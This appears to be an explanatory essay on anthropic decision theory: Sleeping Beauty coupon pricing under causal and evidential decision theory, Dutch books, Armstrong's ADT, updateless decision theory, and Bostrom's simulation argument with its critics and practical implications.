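In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) asks what is the most Beauty should pay for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. She can buy one each time she wakes.

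On Sunday she can answer this without any self-locating probability. At a price of x, she loses x after heads. After tails she buys two coupons and gains 2(1 − x). A policy of buying therefore has an expected value of

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive if x is below two thirds of a pound, or about 67p.

Once she is awake, her highest price depends on her probability rule and her decision theory together:

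| | Expected gain from buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x | 67p |
| CDT with halfing | 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x | 50p |
| EDT with thirding | 2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x | 80p |
| EDT with halfing | 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x | 67p |

Under CDT, Beauty counts only the coupon in front of her. Under EDT, she counts two coupons after tails, because buying now is evidence that she also buys at the other waking. To get the price right, she must count the extra waking exactly once. A thirder who follows CDT counts it in the probability of tails, and a halfer who follows EDT counts it in the payoff. A thirder who follows EDT counts it in both and pays too much, while a halfer who follows CDT counts it in neither and pays too little.

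### Bets that guarantee a loss

In 2010 the philosopher R. A. Briggs gave a general version of this result using Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The agent must know how the bets will be offered, because anyone can lose money when deceived. A bookmaker who wants to guarantee that Beauty loses must therefore offer the same bet at every waking. If he offered it only on Monday, she would know from the offer that it was Monday.

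The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had already found a Dutch book against halfers who follow CDT, and Briggs found one against thirders who follow EDT. With round numbers, they work like this:

| | Coin | Sunday's bet | Bet at each waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against CDT with halfing | Heads | −£13 | +£11 | −£2 |
| | Tails | +£16 | −£9, twice | −£2 |
| Against EDT with thirding | Heads | +£17 | −£19 | −£2 |
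| | Tails | −£14 | +£6, twice | −£2 |

Briggs also proved that no such trap works against CDT with thirding or EDT with halfing. Let P(w) be the probability of a world w before Beauty considers where in it she might be, N(w) the number of wakings there that she can't tell apart, and X(w) what a bet pays at each of them. Agents of either kind accept a bet exactly when

Σ P(w) × N(w) × X(w) > 0

The proof assumes that Beauty bets the same way whenever she has the same information, and that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin.

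Briggs found the same pattern when the aim is accuracy instead of money. Suppose Beauty's penalty at each waking is the squared difference between her credence in heads and the truth (1 for heads, 0 for tails). A credence of 1/3 minimises her expected total penalty over all her wakings, but if she averages the penalties within each outcome of the coin before taking the expectation, the best credence is 1/2. Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should care about the total and evidential decision theorists about the average.

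A halfer who follows CDT can deny that the guaranteed loss shows she is irrational. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post by Schwarz, describes a bet that wins $60 after heads and loses $40 at each waking after tails. A halfer who follows EDT expects to lose $10 overall, so she declines. Schwarz thinks Beauty shouldn't follow EDT, because the $10 measures only how bad it would be to learn that she bets. A halfer who follows CDT counts only what this one bet causes, so she expects to gain $10 and accepts. She will tend to lose money, but two-boxers already believe that rational people sometimes lose money.

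### Trouble for the evidential pairing

EDT with halfing is less secure than these results suggest. Suppose a friend leaves red paper in Beauty's room on one day and blue paper on the other, choosing the order at random and independently of the coin. If she sees red, many halfers have to lower their credence in heads to 1/3, because she was certain to see red after tails but had only an even chance of seeing it after heads. Thirding gives 1/3 with or without the paper. Briggs counts this in favour of thirding, and so as a weak reason to prefer CDT. Conitzer (2015) also argues against the version of halfing that Briggs pairs with EDT, in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*.

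The colored paper can affect her bets too. If Beauty thinks that buying a coupon when she sees red is evidence that she would also buy one when she sees blue, she again counts the extra waking twice, and under EDT she will pay up to 80p. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) shows that EDT can lead both halfers and thirders into a guaranteed loss in a variant of the problem. The argument requires that an act be evidence about what the agent would do with different but "symmetric" information. This is plausible for red and blue paper, and an evidential decision theorist who denied it would have trouble explaining why twins should cooperate when one wears red shoes and the other wears blue.

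CDT may not always avoid Dutch books either. An abstract for the University of Oxford's *DPhil Seminar* (2023) describes a variant in which both theories permit accepting a Dutch book, and the speaker argues that accepting it is rational. If the speaker is right, whether someone would accept a guaranteed loss is a poor test of whether their beliefs are rational.

### What follows if every copy buys?

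Armstrong thinks people who face copying or memory loss should stop looking for the right probability. A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT usually buy the same coupons, so we can't tell from their choices which of them has the right credence. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses only the ordinary chance of the coin, what the agent wants, and the fact that identical copies choose alike, all of which both sides accept. The agent asks what follows if all the copies linked to it choose an option, rather than which copy it is.

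For identical copies, Armstrong relies on three principles:

1. Consistency over time: an agent can commit to a future decision, unless their later self will have forgotten the commitment or will want something different.
2. Irrelevant outside details: how a problem came about doesn't matter if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same.
3. Irrelevant inside details: if two problems allow the same combinations of linked choices, and each combination is worth the same to every agent, the agents should choose the same way in both.

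If Beauty wants all her winnings to go to one cause, she needs only the first principle. On Sunday she works out that buying is worthwhile at any price below 67p, and she commits to buying if the price is that low.

Armstrong needs the second principle when nobody existed on Sunday, for instance if a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails. He argues that the people created should choose as an earlier Beauty would have wanted. To support this, he imagines that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday and can buy the memories back. It seems she shouldn't, since nothing in them would help her decide. But a person who never had an earlier self might still ask why she should follow the wishes of an imaginary one.

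The third principle, which matters when copies are selfish, is the most doubtful. A causal decision theorist can object that it considers only outcomes in which the copies choose alike, when under CDT agents should not assume that they will. Armstrong replies that selfish agents would all gain if everyone followed the principle. That is true, but as with the visible bomb, an agent can benefit from having a policy and still do better by departing from it when the time comes.

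Agents who aren't identical can also link their choices. Armstrong calls a belief about how two agents' choices match "self-confirming" if it comes true whenever both hold it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two such agents, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming because it leads both to cooperate, while "we will choose differently" leads both to defect and so turns out false. An agent who follows ADT adopts self-confirming beliefs with anyone who will do the same. Often several such beliefs are available, and some suit one agent better than the other. Armstrong leaves open how agents should settle on one, so the theory is incomplete for non-identical agents.

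### The price depends on what the copies want

If the copies would rather have the money for themselves, they can be selfish in two ways, which Armstrong distinguishes by naming the possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Only one of them exists after heads, equally likely to be either, while both exist after tails. A "physically" selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about her own body, so she places no value on a world that contains only Snow White. A "psychologically" selfish one counts whoever exists after heads as herself, because that person has the same mind, but she cares about only one of the two people after tails.

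| What the copies want | Value if heads | Value if tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for a shared cause, or the greatest total welfare | −x | 2(1 − x) | 67p |
| The highest average welfare among the copies | −x | 1 − x | 50p |
| Their own gain ("physically" selfish) | −x or 0, equally likely | 1 − x | 67p |
| Their own gain ("psychologically" selfish) | −x | 1 − x | 50p |

So people with the same evidence can rationally pay different prices, and Armstrong suggests this is why intuitions about anthropic puzzles conflict. Someone who imagines Beauty caring about both of her wakings will find 67p natural, while someone who imagines her averaging over them will prefer 50p.

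The average can also include people outside the experiment. If there are K of them, the highest price is

2(1 + K) / (4 + 3K)

The break-even price is 50p when K is 0, about 65p when K is 10, and nearly 67p when K is 1,000. Under SSA, the probability of heads likewise moved from 1/2 towards 1/3 as the reference class grew. For Armstrong, the unanswerable question of who belongs in the class is replaced by the question of whom the agent cares about, which can have an answer.

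Armstrong applies the theory to a version of the Presumptuous Philosopher in which the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains a trillion trillion. An altruistic philosopher, who cares about everyone's total welfare, should bet on the large universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. He can do so without thinking the large universe is more likely, because a winning bet there pays off for a trillion trillion people. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, so the paradox disappears, but this holds only for psychological selfishness. A philosopher who cares about his own body, and gives no weight to worlds where that body doesn't exist, should accept the same odds as the altruist.

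It is therefore doubtful that ADT avoids the old dispute for selfish people. To choose between 50p and 67p, a selfish Beauty must decide whether she would exist in a world where only Snow White wakes, which is very similar to what halfers and thirders were arguing about. Armstrong thinks the difficulty shows that selfishness isn't a stable idea, but selfish people will still want to know which price to pay.

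### Updateless decision theory

ADT is a special case of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai (2009) set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared on 13 August 2009 and didn't yet use the name UDT.

Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensations, and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. Since S doesn't know which world-program is the real one, it gives each of them a weight. It then chooses as follows:

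1. For each possible Y, it works out how every world-program would run if S returned Y whenever it received X.
2. It multiplies the value of each result by that world-program's weight and adds up the products.
3. It returns the Y with the highest total.

S never calculates which of its instances it is, and it never uses X to rule out a world. It can ignore worlds where nothing receives X or depends on S's answer to X, but only because its choice makes no difference there. Beauty's case has two world-programs of equal weight, one that calls S once and one that calls it twice with the same input. If S cares about total winnings, it again buys at any price below 67p. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes this as being all your copies at once until you learn the day, and acting as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday.

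This first version has trouble when instances with different inputs need to cooperate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and another sees 2, and both win a prize only if one answers A and the other B. Each can choose well only if it knows what the other will do. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal account of the later version, which ranks complete plans. Before looking at its input, the agent considers every function f from inputs to outputs and calculates

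EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability of the history E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the value of that history. It finds the best f and then does whatever f prescribes for the input it has received. Here a plan such as "A for 1, B for 2" wins.

Updateless choice also avoids the bad ratifiable policies that CDT with thirding permits. A commenter on *CDT EDT UDT* recalls a case in which an absent-minded driver should always continue, but if his policy is to always exit, he finds no reason to change it. The commenter calls the reasoning behind this "obviously crazy". An updateless driver compares the two policies and chooses to always continue.

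UDT still needs a way to work out what would follow from an output that S may not give, which is the same gap that critics find in FDT. It also needs a way to translate what a person wants into preferences about how programs run. Nobody knows how to supply either. People also disagree about why anyone should be updateless. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) considers an agent that rewires itself to be updateless and then meets a predictor that had examined it before the change. An agent that started out with CDT has no reason to honour the earlier prediction, but one that started out with EDT might, because the rewiring is evidence of what the predictor foresaw. An agent that cares about worlds that never happened wouldn't need to rewire itself.

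### Choosing without a list of minds

An agent who gives up self-locating probabilities no longer has to know which systems are conscious. A thirder who follows CDT does need to know this, because she counts only the things she might be. Suppose that after tails the second instance runs on a computer, and Beauty is certain that it has no experiences. She concludes that she isn't that instance, gives tails a probability of 1/2, and pays at most 50p. But if the winnings go to charity, the computer's purchases raise as much money as hers do, so she should still pay up to 67p. She reaches this limit under ADT or UDT because she counts every system whose choice is linked to hers, conscious or not.

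Some people would keep the list but have the agent use whichever theory of consciousness turns out to be correct. The objection is that the resulting decision theory can't give definite advice until somebody settles one of the hardest questions in philosophy, even when only money for a charity is at stake.

However, an agent that cares about welfare still needs the list, because its values depend on consciousness even though ADT itself does not. A Beauty who wants the greatest total welfare has to know whether the computer can enjoy its winnings. If it can't, only one person benefits when the coin lands tails, and Beauty's limit falls to 50p.

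Precise probabilities may not be available anyway. *Sleeping beauty should be imprecise* argues that Beauty's evidence is incomplete, so her credence in heads should be the whole range from 0 to 1/2. Under CDT, she should then buy below 50p, but the range doesn't settle whether she should buy at prices between 50p and £1, while the calculation she made on Sunday does.

### Is there still something to believe?

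Beauty may still have a correct credence. *Bayesian Beauty* says many people accept that halfers shouldn't bet at the odds that match their beliefs, which casts doubt on the idea that a person's bets reveal their credences. Armstrong infers that credences no longer serve a purpose here, but one could equally infer that bets were never a reliable guide to them. Even with a good rule for choosing, Dr. Evil would want to know whether he is about to suffer.

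Science seems to need beliefs too, since experiments are meant to tell us what the world is like. Wei Dai shows that UDT can reproduce ordinary learning. In his example, S gives the probability that each ball drawn from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red and five white balls, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The best plan is to report the proportion of red balls left, so after one red ball is drawn, S should answer 4/9, as someone who updates would.

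But only one instance of S sees each draw. With copies, S would also have to decide whether to add or average their scores, and Beauty's best answer is 1/3 if she adds and 1/2 if she averages.

The choice between total and average winnings can even determine whether an observation counts as evidence. In the red-screen case, where one instance sees red after heads and ten do after tails, an instance that sees red and cares about the group's total winnings should pay up to 91p for the coupon on tails. One that cares only about the average winnings of those who see red should pay no more than 50p, as if it had not seen the screen. It is hard to accept that a red screen is evidence for tails only for instances that care about the total.

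## Should the possibility that the whole world is simulated change what you do?

Dr. Evil and the player in Newcomb's problem suspect they may be simulations because they know about a particular duplicate or predictor. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) gives everyone a reason to suspect the same. If advanced civilisations run enough simulations of their ancestors, most people who seem to be living in the early 21st century are simulated, and you may be one of them.

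### Three possibilities

Bostrom calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physics allows. He argues that at least one of these claims is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running simulations of their own past.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

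Let P be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people who are simulated is then

f = (P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested civilisation runs a million, then P × I × N is 100. There are then 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, so f is about 99 percent.

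N could be far larger than a million. Bostrom assumes 100 billion people who each live 50 years, with brains that perform between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Simulating all their brains would take about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations. (Bostrom's own total is about a tenth of this, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it could finish in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The simulators could also leave out most of the Earth's interior and fill in microscopic details only when somebody looked.

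The formula can fail if the civilisations that run simulations are unusually small. Carlsmith describes a case with two civilisations. One has 10 people and runs 1,000 simulations of 10 people each, while the other has a billion people and runs none. The formula implies that nearly everyone is simulated, but only about one person in 100,000 is. Bostrom and a colleague proposed a patch in 2011.

Two premises connect the formula to what you should believe about yourself. The first is computationalism, or at least the claim that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the brain's computations in enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse. The second is what Bostrom calls a bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing about your experiences suggests which group you are in, your probability of being simulated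 should be x. Similarly, if 60 percent of people carry a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects, you should be 60 percent confident that you carry it. Bostrom's principle goes further than Elga's Indifference principle, which covers only people whose experiences feel exactly the same.

Bostrom suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly among the three possibilities, which makes the probability of being simulated about one third. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris defends the second possibility and concludes that the simulation argument gives little support to the third.

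Bostrom arrives at one third by assuming the first premise. If computationalism is false and simulations have no minds, nobody who has experiences is simulated. Someone who gives computationalism a probability of 50 percent and otherwise agrees with Bostrom should therefore be about 17 percent confident of being simulated.

In the example with 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, the probability that you are simulated falls from 99 percent to 49.5 percent under SSA, if the reference class is everyone with human-type experiences. Under SIA it falls only to 98 percent, because your existence is then strong evidence for the view on which there are more minds. Doubts about computationalism therefore weaken the argument, but they make the possibility negligible only if they are very strong.

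### What could a simulated person know about computers?

Bostrom's estimate of N relies on scientific evidence about computers. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, argues that Bostrom can't consistently use this evidence. The comparison with DNA works only if nothing you have observed bears on whether you are simulated, which would mean you have no good evidence that your hands are physical. But it would be strange to doubt that your hands are physical while trusting calculations about the limits of planet-sized computers, since your evidence for physical hands seems at least as good.

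A simulated person might still learn something about the real computers, because no simulated machine can do more computing than the machine that runs it. A powerful computer inside the simulation would therefore imply a powerful one outside. Birch answers that the simulators only have to make such computers *look* possible, which they could do by simulating one person's experiences. That person could infer only that some civilisation can run at least one simulation, and running even one might take a computer the size of a galaxy.

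In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) replies that we can trust the conclusion whether or not we are simulated. If we aren't, our evidence about computers is reliable and the argument works. If we are, he says, the third possibility is true. But Birch had already pointed out that a civilisation that can run very few simulations could be simulating us, in which case almost everyone else might be unsimulated. So Bostrom's reply supports only a weaker conclusion, which adds "we are simulated" as a fourth possibility.

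Birch thinks the weaker conclusion doesn't tell us how confident to be that we are simulated. Suppose you hear that 60 percent of people carry the DNA sequence, but you know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you are a carrier, the true figure could be anything, so you have no obvious reason to be 60 percent confident that you are one.

That seems right, but the effect depends on how often carriers hear the same figure. Suppose 60 percent of people really are carriers, and every non-carrier hears the figure but only one carrier in ten does. Of 100 people, 40 non-carriers and 6 carriers hear it, so someone who hears it should be 13 percent confident of being a carrier. Now suppose there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and only a tenth of the simulated people see evidence like ours. Simulated people who see such evidence still outnumber unsimulated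 people by ten to one. Birch's objection is therefore strongest against giving Bostrom's figures a high probability in the first place.

### An argument without the figures

Carlsmith tries to avoid the problem by not assuming that Bostrom's claims about computers are likely to be true. He considers a group such as "people who seem to live early in their civilisation's history", and sets three conditions:

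1. You know that you belong to the group.
2. If you knew only this, and that a fraction x of the group is simulated, you should be x confident that you are simulated.
3. The rest of your evidence gives you no reason to change that probability.

If all three hold, you can't give much probability to the claim that almost everyone in the group is simulated but you aren't. For example, if you are 20 percent confident that the group has 999,999 simulated members for every unsimulated one, you can give a probability of at most one in five million to both this being true and you being unsimulated.

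Someone who thinks that seeing the stars is evidence that they are unsimulated will reject the third condition. Carlsmith answers by imagining a scientist in a white room who is about to press a button. If the scientist is unsimulated, pressing it will create a billion simulated people with exactly the same experiences. In the scientist's place, Carlsmith would not feel comfortable believing that he was unsimulated. He doubts he would be more comfortable with that belief if the simulations differed slightly, say in the random speckles of light that each person sees. His best guess is that the reasoning also extends to ancestor simulations, whose inhabitants have different lives but no better way of telling that they are simulated.

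This limits which beliefs you can combine, but it doesn't establish how likely you are to be simulated. Suppose someone is 20 percent confident that most people like them are simulated, but certain that they themselves aren't. They have to change one of those beliefs. They could become 20 percent confident that they are simulated, or they could decide that large numbers of simulations are almost impossible. Carlsmith compares the second response to deciding that the button must be broken, but he doesn't claim to know which probabilities people should end up with.

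The philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued that we should be almost certain we are simulated. Suppose that if you are unsimulated, there is a 1 percent chance that your world is crowded, with a billion simulated people for every unsimulated one, and a 99 percent chance that it has no simulated people. Under Carlsmith's conditions, you are a billion times as likely to be simulated in a crowded world as to be unsimulated in one. Since 1 percent of a billion is ten million, you are at least ten million times as likely to be simulated as unsimulated overall. Carlsmith replies that you can lower the 1 percent estimate instead of accepting this conclusion. This seems reasonable, since whoever made the estimate had probably assumed that they weren't simulated.

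### How to keep the simulators interested

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) argues that even a modest chance of being simulated should affect your choices, because you should weigh the consequences of your acts in every world you might be in. He guesses at the simulators' motives from the reasons people run simulations today, and expects most simulations to be for entertainment.

One of his examples is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for a single night so that a visitor from the future can attend. A simulated guest who wants to live as long as possible should keep the visitor amused and discourage anyone from leaving. The guest has less reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation contains neither the guest's old age nor Ethiopia.

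You wouldn't know that you were at such a party, but Hanson thinks some general advice follows:

| Advice | What it assumes about the simulators |
|---|---|
| Live more for today | They rarely run a simulation through all of history |
| Care less about distant people | They fill in the background with crude programs or old recordings |
| Be entertaining and take part in important events | They want a good story and may drop dull characters |
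| Keep famous people happy | They like to play famous people, and stop when they are bored |
| Live a praiseworthy life | They reward and punish people, by standards we can guess |

Some of these assumptions conflict. Hanson suggests that being outrageous or violent might hold an audience's attention, but simulators who reward virtue might punish the same behaviour.

The advice to care less about distant people also depends on there being many simulations with very few real minds. Bostrom calculates that most simulated people would live in single-mind simulations only if those outnumbered ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one. He also doubts that a background character could behave just like a person without being conscious. A commenter on the forum post *Is Our Universe A Newcomb's Paradox Simulation?* adds that you should probably still act altruistically if you are unsure how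 much detail a simulation includes.

### Could it be dangerous to find out?

In 2012 a group of physicists proposed looking for evidence of a simulation in high-energy cosmic rays. If the simulators represented space as a grid of points, the grid might affect the directions the rays come from. Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that such experiments could get us killed, because the simulators might shut us down if we found evidence. We would learn very little from finding none, since a better simulation would leave no trace.

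Greene assumes that the simulators may be researchers studying how history could have gone differently. For example, to learn what caused the First World War, they would run a huge number of simulations with different starting conditions. If the people in one simulation discovered that they were simulated, and this changed how they lived, their history would no longer be a good guide to what unsimulated people would have done. Greene also assumes that the researchers would end that simulation instead of repairing it, as programmers usually do with a program that has gone wrong.

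Greene doesn't claim that this is likely. He argues that scientists shouldn't run an experiment unless the chance that it will destroy us is exceedingly small. He thinks that if the Large Hadron Collider had carried even a 0.001 percent risk of destroying us, only extreme benefits could have justified using it.

However, the simulators might want to know what happens after people think they have found such evidence. People in an unsimulated world could mistakenly announce the same discovery, so the results would still be useful to a historian. Greene allows an exception only for simulations designed to study the discovery.

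Bostrom agrees that we probably shouldn't run a test that would give a clear answer, but doubts we could design one. Advanced simulators would have little reason to use a crude grid, and they could alter our instruments' readings or our memories. Thinking about the simulation argument carries no similar risk, because people in an unsimulated world would think about it too.

Greene sees another danger in running our own ancestor simulations. If we are simulated, our simulators' computer would have to run those simulations too, and the simplest way to prevent endless simulations within simulations is to end any world that starts running one.

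He illustrates the choice with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that would simulate her past life millions of times. The program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Running it is worth 1 to her if she is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0. Under EDT she should not run it, because deciding to run it is evidence that the unsimulated Margaret ran it too, and in that case the Margaret making the decision is almost certainly simulated.

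CDT gives no stable answer. If she expects to run the program, she should think she is simulated and refuse. If she expects to refuse, she should think she is not simulated and run it. Randomising can produce a ratifiable policy, meaning one she has no reason to depart from, but which policy that is depends on how she assigns probabilities. If the program makes a million simulations, the ratifiable probability of running it is about one in a million for a thirder and about one half for a halfer.

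If almost every advanced civilisation refused to run simulations for Margaret's reasons, Bostrom's second possibility would be true, and we would probably not be simulated. But almost all of them would have to share her fear. A civilisation that thought its simulators would tolerate more simulations might run them.

### Do the unknowns cancel out?

Bostrom thinks that being simulated shouldn't radically change how we live. He argues that we know so little about the simulators that studying the world we see is still the best way to predict what will happen in it. In the FAQ he recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals. He says that Hanson's considerations may be sound but are weak, and that other considerations partly offset them.

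Simulators who want entertainment might keep a world running because its people are dramatic, while simulators studying history might discard it because its people have started performing for an audience. If these two possibilities are about equally likely and equally important, they cancel out and leave you with the reasons you already had. Nobody has shown that all such possibilities cancel exactly, but without better evidence about the simulators, it is hard to say which actions any imbalance would favor.

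The argument for living more for today is harder to offset, because it depends partly on how much computing a simulation takes. Whatever their purpose, simulators with a fixed amount of computing power can run more short simulations than long ones. If you are probably in a short one, it will probably end before your long-term plans produce results.

### Choosing for everyone in your position

Tomasik (2016) thinks the possibility that we are simulated greatly raises the relative importance of helping people now. *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* assumes that advanced civilisations may run many relatively short simulations containing copies of us. When you help someone now, your copies do the same, which multiplies the good, whereas work to improve the distant future does good only in a world that lasts. Tomasik doesn't claim to prove that short-term help is better.

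He suggests thinking of yourself as deciding for all your copies, as in Armstrong's anthropic decision theory. Suppose there are 100 people in short simulations for every unsimulated person in your position. Each can either help people now, which does an amount of good s, or work on a plan that does an amount of good L, but only in the unsimulated world. If they all choose alike, helping now does 101s of good in total and the plan does L, so the plan is better if L is more than 101s.

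You get the same answer by asking which one you are. Your chance of being unsimulated is 1/101, so the plan has an expected value of L/101, compared with s for helping now. The calculation still works if the simulated people aren't exact copies of you, provided that Bostrom's indifference principle holds.

The two methods can disagree if you are unsure whether simulations have minds. Suppose you think computationalism is 50 percent likely. Helping a simulated person with no mind does no good, so the expected total good from everyone in your position helping now is 51 × s, and you should choose the plan only if L is more than 51 times s. A thirder who follows CDT agrees. But a halfer who follows CDT is about 50.5 percent confident of being unsimulated, and so prefers the plan if L is more than about twice s.

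Either way, the unsimulated people can matter most to the choice even if they are rare, because their actions might affect an enormous future. But a larger future also has room for more simulations, so its size alone doesn't determine whether the unsimulated people matter most.

Suppose our descendants could support F lives, and they use one ten-thousandth of that capacity for short simulations that each take as much capacity as 10 billion lives. They can then run F/10¹⁴ simulations. If you would help 100 people in each, you would help F/10¹² simulated people in total. A plan that raises the probability of the whole future by b adds b × F lives on average. If helping someone now does as much good as adding one future life, the plan does more good than helping people now when b is above one in a trillion, however large F is. Shorter simulations would use less capacity, so our descendants could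 run more of them, but your help would have less time to do good in each.
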